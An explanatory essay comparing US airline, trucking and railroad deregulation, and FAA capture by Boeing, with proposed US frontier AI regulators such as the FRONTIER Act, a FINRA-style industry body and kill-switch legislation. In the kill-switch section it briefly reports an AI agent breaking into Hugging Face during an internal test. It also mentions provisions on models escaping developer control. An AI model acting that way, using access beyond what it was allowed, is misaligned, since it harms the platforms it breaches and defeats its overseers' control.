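National market share can be misleading, however, because a passenger flying from Boston to Denver can choose only among the airlines on that route. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. A route split evenly between two airlines scores 0.5, and a route with only one airline scores 1. The average US route scored about 0.55 in 1980, 0.41 in 1986 and 0.46 in 2008–11. Competition on the average route was therefore weaker in 2008–11 than in the mid-1980s, but still stronger than just after deregulation.

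Passengers at an airport dominated by one airline tend to pay more. Defenders of the airlines say this is because hubs attract more business travellers, who buy expensive tickets. Borenstein and Rose reject this explanation, partly because researchers often identified leisure travellers by their cheap tickets, which makes the argument circular. The Cato Institute's *Competition without Apology* instead defends the airlines by citing Memphis, which had the largest increase in concentration of any single-airline hub between 1984 and 1988, but where fares rose by only 0.7 per cent. One city is weak evidence, but the problem does seem to have eased later. Differences in fares between airports had nearly halved from their 1996 peak by 2011, as low-cost airlines expanded.

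The best reply to the critics is that the government allowed too many mergers. The CAB had usually refused a merger unless one of the airlines was about to fail, but the Department of Transportation approved eight between 1986 and early 1989. Morrison and Winston studied six of these and found that three left travellers worse off. They blame the change in merger policy, which they say coincided with deregulation but did not result from it. The Roosevelt Institute found that fares rose on the routes most affected by the later merger of United and Continental, while average fares fell after American merged with US Airways.

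Blaming merger policy only partly answers the critics, because once Congress stopped controlling fares, passengers depended on competition to protect them, and supporters of deregulation needed the government to preserve that competition. ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank, objects to treating Southwest as one of a "Big Four", because for decades the larger airlines cut their fares by an average of 30 per cent when Southwest entered a route or threatened to. Those cuts are a good reason to consider how airlines compete as well as how many there are, but they also show how much passengers have depended on a single company.

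Scarce airport space makes it harder for another airline like Southwest to emerge. In 1985 the government created tradable rights, called slots, to take off and land at four crowded airports. It gave most of the slots to the airlines already there, much as Congress had given existing airlines their certificates in 1938. To keep a rival out, a dominant airline can buy more slots than it needs, and it has to use each one on only 80 per cent of days to retain it. Established airlines have also paid for new terminals in return for preferential access to gates.

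Opening up slots and gates is difficult. In 2000 Congress suspended the limits on flights by small planes at LaGuardia, and by September a third of the airport's flights were late, with delays averaging more than 40 minutes. Higher charges at busy times might ration the runways better, but a federal court struck down such a plan in Boston because it was too hard on small aircraft. Borenstein and Rose warn that even where a hub airline can charge too much, its fares may be no less efficient than those a regulator would set.

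## Which regulatory functions outlived the two agencies?

Congress kept federal control over railroad mergers, some railroad rates, international air routes and subsidised flights to small towns. The Department of Transportation now holds most of the CAB's surviving powers, and most of the ICC's are held by the Surface Transportation Board (STB), a small agency that opened in January 1996. Companies entering domestic trucking or air travel no longer have to show that the public needs their service. Both agencies had already lost their safety duties by 1967.

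### Who holds the powers now?

| Power | Old holder | Present holder |
|---|---|---|
| International air routes | CAB | Department of Transportation |
| Fitness of new airlines | CAB | Department of Transportation |
| Unfair and deceptive practices by airlines | CAB | Department of Transportation |
| Antitrust immunity for international airline alliances | CAB | Department of Transportation |
| Subsidised flights to small towns | CAB | Department of Transportation |
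| Airline mergers | CAB | Justice Department, since 1989 |
| Railroad mergers | ICC | STB |
| Disputes over railroad rates | ICC | STB |
| Building and abandoning railroad lines | ICC | STB |
| Registration and insurance of truckers | ICC | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, since 2000 |

Incumbents can still use some of these powers against newcomers. For example, US citizens must control any airline that flies within the country. When Virgin America applied for a certificate in December 2005, established airlines argued that its British investor, Virgin Group, controlled it. The Department tentatively refused the application a year later, then approved it in 2007 after the company changed its ownership arrangements and agreed to replace its chief executive. The objections delayed Virgin America by many months, but under the CAB its rivals could probably have kept it out altogether.

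Alliance immunity lets airlines from different countries set fares and schedules together, much as the 1948 law let truckers do. Northwest and KLM received it in 1993. Whether passengers benefit depends on the route. Someone flying from a small American city to a small European one may pay less, because the partners can set one fare for the whole trip instead of each adding its own markup. But if the partners were the only two airlines flying between their main hubs, immunity removes the competition on that route.

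A new trucker now registers with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, shows proof of insurance and agrees to follow the safety rules. Financial requirements can still favour larger firms. In 2012 Congress raised the bond required of freight brokers from $10,000 to $75,000. The main brokers' association supported the increase as protection against fraud, while an association of small brokers went to court to stop it.

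### What disappeared, and who ended it?

| Power | When it ended | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|
| State control of interstate airlines' fares and routes | 1978 | Congress |
| CAB control of domestic air routes | End of 1981 | Congress, in the 1978 Act |
| CAB control of domestic air fares | End of 1982 | Congress, in the 1978 Act |
| Filing of truck tariffs | 1994 for most individual rates, and 1995 for most others | Congress |
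| State control of truck rates, routes and services | January 1995 | Congress, in a 1994 aviation law |
| Antitrust immunity for truck rate bureaus | January 2008 | STB |

Tariff filing did a good deal of harm in its last years. After 1980 many truckers offered customers discounts without filing them, although the law still bound them to the filed rate. When some of these truckers went bankrupt, those handling the bankruptcies billed the customers for the difference. One customer, Primary Steel, got a bill for about $188,000. The ICC thought it unreasonable to collect more than the agreed rate, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Maislin Industries v. Primary Steel* (1990) that the commission could not excuse customers on that ground. In 1993 Congress let customers settle such claims for less, and in 1994 it ended most filing.

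State control lasted even longer than the federal system it resembled. In 1994, 41 jurisdictions still regulated trucking within their borders to some degree. Congress ended this by preempting state law with federal law, but left the states free to enforce safety and insurance rules. Parcel companies had a strong interest in the change. A federal appeals court had already freed Federal Express from California's rules in 1991 because it counted as an airline, and United Parcel Service wanted the same freedom for its trucks.

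The rate bureaus outlived the ICC by twelve years. Congress had left their antitrust immunity in place but told the STB to review it periodically, and in 2007 the board decided that the bureaus' agreements no longer served the public interest. Truckers could still publish freight classifications together, but without that immunity.

### A ten-year subsidy that became permanent

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set end dates for both the CAB and Essential Air Service, a new subsidy for flights to small towns. The CAB closed on schedule, but Congress extended the subsidy, which was due to expire in 1988, for ten years in 1987 and removed its time limit in 1996.

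When Congress passed the Act, it guaranteed some service to 746 communities then on an airline's certificate, although most never needed a subsidy. If no airline will serve an eligible town without a subsidy, the Department invites bids. The subsidy covers the gap between the winning airline's costs and its revenue, plus a small profit. Suppose flights to a town cost $3 million a year and bring in $1 million, and the Department allows a profit of 5 per cent of costs (the costs and revenue are invented). The government would pay $2.15 million, or $215 per passenger if 10,000 people used the flights.

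The programme cost about $37 million in 1995 and more than $100 million in 2002. By the mid-2020s it cost roughly $500 million a year, paid partly from charges on foreign aircraft that cross US airspace without landing. After inflation, that is about six times the 1995 figure and somewhat more than the government paid under the CAB in 1975, but about a twelfth of what the airlines' trade association predicted that year.

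Stigler's reasoning about small costs and large benefits explains much of the programme's survival. The subsidy costs each taxpayer a few dollars a year, while a town may lose its only airline without it. Many of these towns are in thinly populated states, which each have as many senators as California. When the Trump administration proposed ending the programme in 2017, Congress slightly increased its funding.

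The cost of open subsidies has at least been easier to limit than that of the CAB's cross-subsidies. In 2012 Congress capped the subsidy at $1,000 per passenger and, outside Alaska and Hawaii, generally required towns within 175 miles of a large or medium-sized hub to average at least ten boarding passengers a day. The Department has often waived the ten-passenger rule.

### What can the STB do for shippers?

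The STB began inside the Department of Transportation with three members. Congress made it a fully independent agency with five members in 2015. Its main job is to protect captive shippers, but using that protection is expensive.

In a large rate case, the shipper has to design an imaginary railroad that carries its freight, and usually other customers' freight along the same track, as efficiently as possible. If the real railroad charges more than the imaginary one would need to cover its costs and a normal return, the rate is too high. The parties argue over everything from the number of locomotives to the price of land. A full case can cost a shipper about $5 million, so it isn't worth bringing for a grain elevator that might save $200,000 a year.

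In 2022 the board tried a cheaper method for small disputes, in which the shipper and the railroad would each propose a rate and the board would choose one. Railroads challenged the rule in court, as they had challenged the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers in the 1890s. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2024 because Congress had not given the board the power to decide cases that way.

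The board's early record on mergers was more favourable to the railroads. In 1996 it let Union Pacific buy Southern Pacific over the Justice Department's objections. The next year the combined railroad became so congested that freight sat for weeks in yards around Houston. In 2000 the board stopped accepting large merger applications while it wrote stricter rules.

### The Union Pacific–Norfolk Southern review

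Union Pacific's proposed $85 billion merger with Norfolk Southern is the first to be reviewed under those rules. Valle and Shepardson explain in *US rail regulator says Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern merger filing incomplete* that the railroads must prove a merger would enhance competition, whereas preserving competition was once enough. The two companies filed nearly 7,000 pages in December 2025. The board returned the application in January because it gave market shares for 2023 but no projections of how the merger would change them.

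The railroads tried again on April 30. The Surface Transportation Board voted unanimously in May to accept the new version of their merger application (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration*, 2026), but put the case on hold until it had more data. It restarted the review in August, with opponents' comments due on November 18 and replies on February 16, 2027 (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). The earliest a decision could come is the second half of 2027 (Railfan & Railroad, *STB Sets Timeline For Merger Review*).

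Union Pacific runs mainly in the West and Norfolk Southern in the East, so their merger would leave most shippers with as many railroads serving them directly as before. The effect on cross-country freight is harder to judge. Today Norfolk Southern can pick up a load in Ohio and transfer it at Chicago to either Union Pacific or BNSF, the other large western railroad. A merged company would have a reason to keep the load on its own tracks, even if BNSF offered a better price for the western part of the trip. But a single railroad would avoid the delay of the transfer and might win freight from trucks.

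Customers disagree about which effect would be larger. Stephens reports in *Merger roundup* that Schneider, a trucking company that also sends containers by rail, supports the merger and says it will still have at least two railroads to choose from in each region. Schneider has a stake in the result, because it had just announced that it was moving its eastern business to Norfolk Southern. In *Ag groups weigh in on merger*, Lassen quotes the Illinois Farm Bureau telling the board that many of its members' shipments depend on one local railroad and on competition farther along the route. Those shippers could not easily switch if the merger went badly, so their objection deserves more weight than Schneider's support.

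Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, illustrated the risk to such customers in March, when he told a conference of shippers that he would probably raise opponents' rates by "3 or 4 extra percent to teach you a lesson". Baratta (2026), in *Union Pacific Tried to Conceal ‘Offhand’ Remarks Threatening Shippers*, reports that a judge at the agency ordered the company to publish the video of his remarks. Union Pacific appealed, but the board unanimously refused to delay the order, and the company released the video on November 5.

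Canadian Pacific Kansas City, a rival railroad, then asked the board to end the review, arguing that the remark had discouraged shippers from taking part. Vena said he had been attempting humour and apologised to anyone who had misunderstood him, according to RTTNews' *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern Say Looking Forward To STB's Continued Evaluation* (2026). Mathews (2026), in *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments*, counted more than 130 new filings by November 20, so many people were still willing to comment, but the count does not show how many captive shippers kept quiet. The board relies on customers to explain how a merger would affect them, and customers served by only one railroad have good reason to avoid annoying it.

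### Can the President dismiss the board's members?

The law still protects STB members from dismissal without cause, in the same words Congress used for the ICC in 1887, but a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 has probably made that protection unenforceable.

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Primus, a Democrat, from the Surface Transportation Board with more than two years left in his term. The only reason the White House gave publicly was that he did not align with the President's "America First agenda". Funk notes in *Fired Surface Transportation Board member sues Trump over his dismissal* that the dismissal broke a 2–2 tie between the parties just before the merger review. Primus had cast the only vote against the previous big railroad merger, in 2023. After meeting Union Pacific's chief executive in September, Trump said the new merger sounded good to him.

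Primus sued, and his chances depended largely on *Humphrey's Executor*. In that 1935 case, the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner without cause. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the President's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to voters. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the precedent now covers at most an agency that exercises no executive power.

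The STB writes rules, decides cases and enforces the law, much as the FTC does. On this basis, FreightWaves' opinion piece *Supreme Court Decision Strengthens President’s Power to Fire STB Member Robert Primus* concludes that Primus will find it very hard to win his case. Primus now also argues that his dismissal was racially discriminatory, which the Constitution would forbid even if the President can otherwise fire him at will. La Opinión's *Trump enfrenta batalla legal por despidos de dos funcionarios afroamericanos de transporte* (2026) describes a similar suit by Alvin Brown, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board. *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that a federal judge has since ruled against Brown and cited the *Slaughter* decision.

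The party limit has also become much weaker, because a President can dismiss members of the other party and leave their seats empty. In June 2026 the STB had three Republicans, the most the law allows, one Democrat and one vacant seat. Chirls (2026), in *Kloster sworn in as STB member*, adds that Trump had nominated the Democrat, Karen Hedlund, for another term.

A President's power to dismiss commissioners could make capture either less or more likely. Ford and Carter ended the ICC's protection of truckers by appointing new commissioners, and they could have done so faster if they had been free to dismiss the old ones. Huntington had wanted to end the ICC's independence for a similar reason. But the same power helps an industry that has the President's support, because the industry no longer has to persuade commissioners he cannot remove.

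Senator Tammy Baldwin said the dismissal looked like an attempt to make the board a rubber stamp for the merger. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need evidence that Union Pacific sought the dismissal and that it changed the outcome. The board has not yet decided the case, and so far it has ruled both for and against the company. It sent back the first application and forced the release of the video, but in September it also refused requests from rival railroads and shippers to stop the deal (Chiem, 2026, *STB Denies Bid To Halt UP-Norfolk Southern Merger Review*).

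### Why safety had already moved

Congress moved safety regulation to other agencies before it abolished the CAB and the ICC. In 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and gave it the CAB's power to write safety rules. The CAB went on investigating accidents until 1967, when the new National Transportation Safety Board took over that work. The ICC had enforced rules on railroad brakes and couplings since 1893 and on truck drivers' hours since the 1930s. The new Department of Transportation took over both duties in 1967.

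In 1975 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, so that investigators could criticise the FAA without answering to the secretary who oversaw it. Because the investigators can recommend changes but not order them, an airline has less to gain by influencing them than by influencing the FAA, which writes the rules and can ground a plane.

This separation made deregulation much easier. Congress could close the CAB without dismissing any aircraft inspectors, and accident rates went on falling. But the FAA had inherited one of the CAB's problems, because Congress had told it to promote air travel as well as make it safe. Congress dropped promotion from the agency's mission only after the ValuJet crash in 1996.

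### Was the FAA captured by Boeing?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

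The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work to certify the plane. Aviation regulators have used company engineers this way for decades, since manufacturers know their designs best and the government would need thousands more specialists to check everything itself. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Some 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. The FAA at first kept some control over approving MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

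Boeing had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The company asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

This looks like corrosive capture, the kind that weakens oversight. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one dispute, specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers accepted Boeing's design. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of responding employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. Boeing and other manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, which Congress granted in a law passed weeks before the first crash. That law came too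 late to affect the MAX's approval, because the FAA had certified the plane in March 2017.

Part of the failure happened because the FAA was misled, not because it sided with Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.) An expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation also defended delegation in 2020 and concluded that the FAA's overall system was sound.

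The committee was probably right that the FAA needs company engineers, but that reliance is a reason to supervise them closely, and the FAA had too few people to do so. The evidence of Boeing's influence is strong enough to show that a safety agency can be captured. The evidence that the FAA knowingly put Boeing's interests first when it approved MCAS is weaker, because its officials did not understand what the software could do.

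Nobody seriously proposed abolishing the FAA in response. In 2020 Congress required it to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and barred Boeing's managers from interfering with their work. The agency had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX before delivery. After a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in January 2024, it also limited how many Boeing could build each month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of the final inspections, saying this would give its own inspectors more time to watch the production line.

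## What powers would a frontier AI regulator have?

Several of the main US proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, but none is known to let a regulator set AI companies' prices or turn away a newcomer because existing developers could already meet demand. The main disagreements are over who would check developers' safety work, how hard it should be to block a model, and whether states could keep stricter laws.

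None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

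### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
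| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

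A company has to pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. One that had spent $2 billion but sold nothing would have only the lightest duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would spare smaller companies as training gets cheaper. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

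Suppose a new, fictional company called Prairie AI has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years. After the Act's first year, Prairie has 90 days from reaching this size to register, name its main owners and pay the fee. After that, it may not develop or run a frontier model without a current registration. But the bill gives no grounds for refusing to register a company. Prairie does not have to prove that the public needs another model, and established developers get no hearing at which to argue that it doesn't. Plains Air faced both obstacles in 1939. Prairie's registration is closer to what a new trucker files today.

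### Licensed verifiers

If Prairie grew into the top tier, it would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed to assess a developer's safety measures. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were good enough.

The verifier judges whether Prairie has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. In the bill, a catastrophe is roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Prairie must open its records, staff and systems to the verifier. It has 14 days to respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the response.

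The verifier cannot block a release, and the bill lists no separate penalty for a developer that declines a recommendation. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Developers choose their own verifiers, so a verifier might be lenient to win business. Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers an incentive to be strict, though it depends on officials discovering the failure.

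The licence also controls the entry of verifiers, though not of developers. If only a few organisations obtained one, a company that had just reached the top tier might struggle to hire a verifier within the 90 days allowed. The sponsors seem to have foreseen this, since GAO would have to report every year on barriers to entry for verifiers. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, expects a competitive market in which verifiers improve their methods.

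### Stopping a model

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order could cover the company's internal use of the model. Suppose Commerce concludes that Prairie's new model could soon help someone release a nerve agent. Commerce must normally warn Prairie first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too close.

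The first order takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days. Prairie has ten days to request a hearing, where Commerce must justify the order. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and Commerce can renew it only by making a new finding. Prairie can challenge the final order in federal court, but generally not the first one. Disobeying either order could cost Prairie $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison.

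Lost business is not a ground for an order, so Prairie's rivals could not use the procedure the way airlines and truckers used protests. Their one other option would be the bill's confidential channel for reporting serious safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model. Officials must review every report from a frontier developer, and the clause does not limit developers to reporting on their own models. A rival's report could prompt an investigation, but it would not delay a release by itself.

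Officials who answer to the President would hold these powers, whereas the ICC and the CAB were independent commissions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, for whom the bill sets no fixed term. The bill also provides little money, because its registration fee covers only the cost of registration. The sponsors' earlier draft, published in June, would have given an existing Commerce office $300 million over three years.

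### Could states keep stricter laws?

The July version of the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies recent laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the bill targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

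This ban covers every company that builds an AI model, including those too small for the federal duties to apply. A state therefore could not require even these developers to undergo an audit of catastrophic risks.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under the June draft, the auditing rules and the broadest limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill has no expiry date. On December 1 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to a three-year limit on state laws, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His objection applies with more force to the July bill's open-ended ban.

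Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a floor. More protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

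A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law on some points and weaker on others. A hypothetical state law might require incident reports within 24 hours but an audit only every two years, while the federal law would allow 72 hours for most reports but require an audit every year. A court that compared the rules one by one might keep the state's deadline and discard its audit rule, while a court that compared the two laws as a whole could decide either way.

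### An industry-run body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator on July 14. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved itself.

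At that point the body could have more control over entry than registration under the FRONTIER Act gives, particularly if it could fail a model. Established developers would also be paying for an organisation that reviewed their future competitors.

The Council's article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because the companies whose debt they rated were paying them. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The article therefore recommends that no AI company's money fund the writing of safety standards. This would help, but a newcomer would also need assurance that its rivals could not influence the tests. The White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA within days of Hassabis's announcement, according to a Bloomberg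 report that the Council cites.

### Government review and shutdown powers

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed mandatory government review of models, and the policy researchers Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart have proposed a new expert agency. Government review would not have to rely on company funding. How closely it resembled a certificate would depend on whether developers had to wait for approval and the grounds on which officials could refuse it.

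The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would leave companies free to release their models but require them to be able to shut those models down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered.

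Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new power might not have applied to that breach, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

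### Anthropic's draft and the June order

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems likely, since the draft has no threat comparable to losing a licence under the FRONTIER Act.

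Commerce would also need a federal court order to block a model. The court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm blocking the model could do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not also direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would override state safety laws much as the FRONTIER Act would, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

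Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape their developers' control, and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published new proposals on November 30.

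Anthropic had a reason to want a court's protection, because in June 2026 the federal government had issued an export-control order against two of its models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people. The government could use them even though no agency was specifically responsible for regulating frontier AI. Developers are therefore already subject to federal control, but not through a procedure designed for AI.

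Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who bypassed this procedure. But an official who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government, might still be able to use export controls.

### What do the companies want?

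Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft shows that the two groups do not agree on who should choose and license the auditors.

Industry groups have concentrated on state laws. Two of them, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, were among those that criticised the draft's limits on the states.

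The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also wants one national standard, and says that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the July bill, but CCIA was not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's argument is plausible for small companies that sell AI products in many states, but weaker against frontier safety laws, which mostly concern companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

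### Comparison with the transport regulators

The FRONTIER Act column in the table follows the text of the July bill. The other two columns follow the accounts by the Council on Foreign Relations and Hashim.

| Power in transport | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's industry-run body | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of entry | Registration without a test of need; emergency orders; licences for verifiers | Review before release, eventually compulsory | A court may block a model at Commerce's request; evaluators need no licence |
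| Price control | None | None reported | None reported |
| Protests by rivals | None, though rivals may report incidents | None reported | None reported |
| Joint action exempt from antitrust law | None | Joint funding, but no exemption reported | None reported |
| Preemption of states | Yes, in three areas; Trahan's revision would spare stricter laws | None reported | Yes, including state orders to suspend a model |
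| Duty to promote the industry | None | None reported | None reported |
| Expiry date | None, though emergency orders lapse | None reported | None reported |

The missing antitrust exemption matters most for the industry-run body, because its members would be competitors working together on the conditions for releasing a model. They might ask for an exemption later, as truckers did for their rate bureaus.

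The FRONTIER Act would not give the regulator a duty like the CAB's to promote its industry. That is less reassuring because the bill would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose general job is to promote American business.

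## What does the transport record predict for a frontier AI regulator?

The transport record suggests that an agency that could decide which AI models companies may sell would face strong pressure to protect the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act would not create that kind of agency. A regulator with the powers in that bill would be more likely to fail by being too lenient with the companies it oversees, and research on AI lobbying so far suggests the same.

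### The argument from history

People who cite the ICC against AI regulation seldom set out their reasoning step by step. It seems to run like this:

1. A few large companies have more at stake in the rules than anyone else, so they work hardest to shape them.
2. An agency that oversees one industry depends on that industry for information.
3. Control of entry gives the agency something valuable to grant or refuse.
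4. The agency will therefore come to shield existing companies from new ones.

The conclusion also requires an assumption missing from the list, that companies would rather be protected from newcomers than left alone. Truckers with certificates and most trunk airlines wanted protection, and the rules that kept rivals out cost them fairly little. Safety rules take time and money to follow, so a developer has a commercial reason to want stricter ones only if they hurt rivals more or prevent something worse.

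The first premise is largely true of AI. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. The public's concern is more general. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) mentions a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if AI developed more slowly, but few of those people will ever read a draft rule about what an auditor may inspect.

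AI companies do not all want the same rules, however. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Here a newcomer tried to use its connections to escape regulation. The ICC also oversaw companies with opposing interests, and the truckers benefited more from its regulation than the much larger railroads did.

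The second premise is probably truer of AI than it was of transport. Airlines and truckers had to publish their prices, so economists could compare them with prices elsewhere. A developer's test results and training methods usually stay private unless the company chooses to release them. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that some of the most useful knowledge, such as how a company weighs one goal against another, is hard to pass on to officials. He adds that leading companies present their own methods as best practice, which competitors who work differently struggle to match.

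Outside assessors have similar trouble. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted what evaluators could see and given them very little time. (All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the subject.)

The risk that companies will swamp officials with technical material looks less worrying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. If companies were swamping officials, their comments should have been full of technical material, but businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. However, the study could not cover what companies tell officials in private, and a company can gain as much by withholding a fact as by supplying one.

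Whether the third premise holds depends on the proposal. Registration under the FRONTIER Act gives officials almost nothing to hand out, while the industry-run body that Hassabis proposed might eventually be able to keep a model off the market. Reason magazine describes an earlier framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that combined a new AI agency with licensing.

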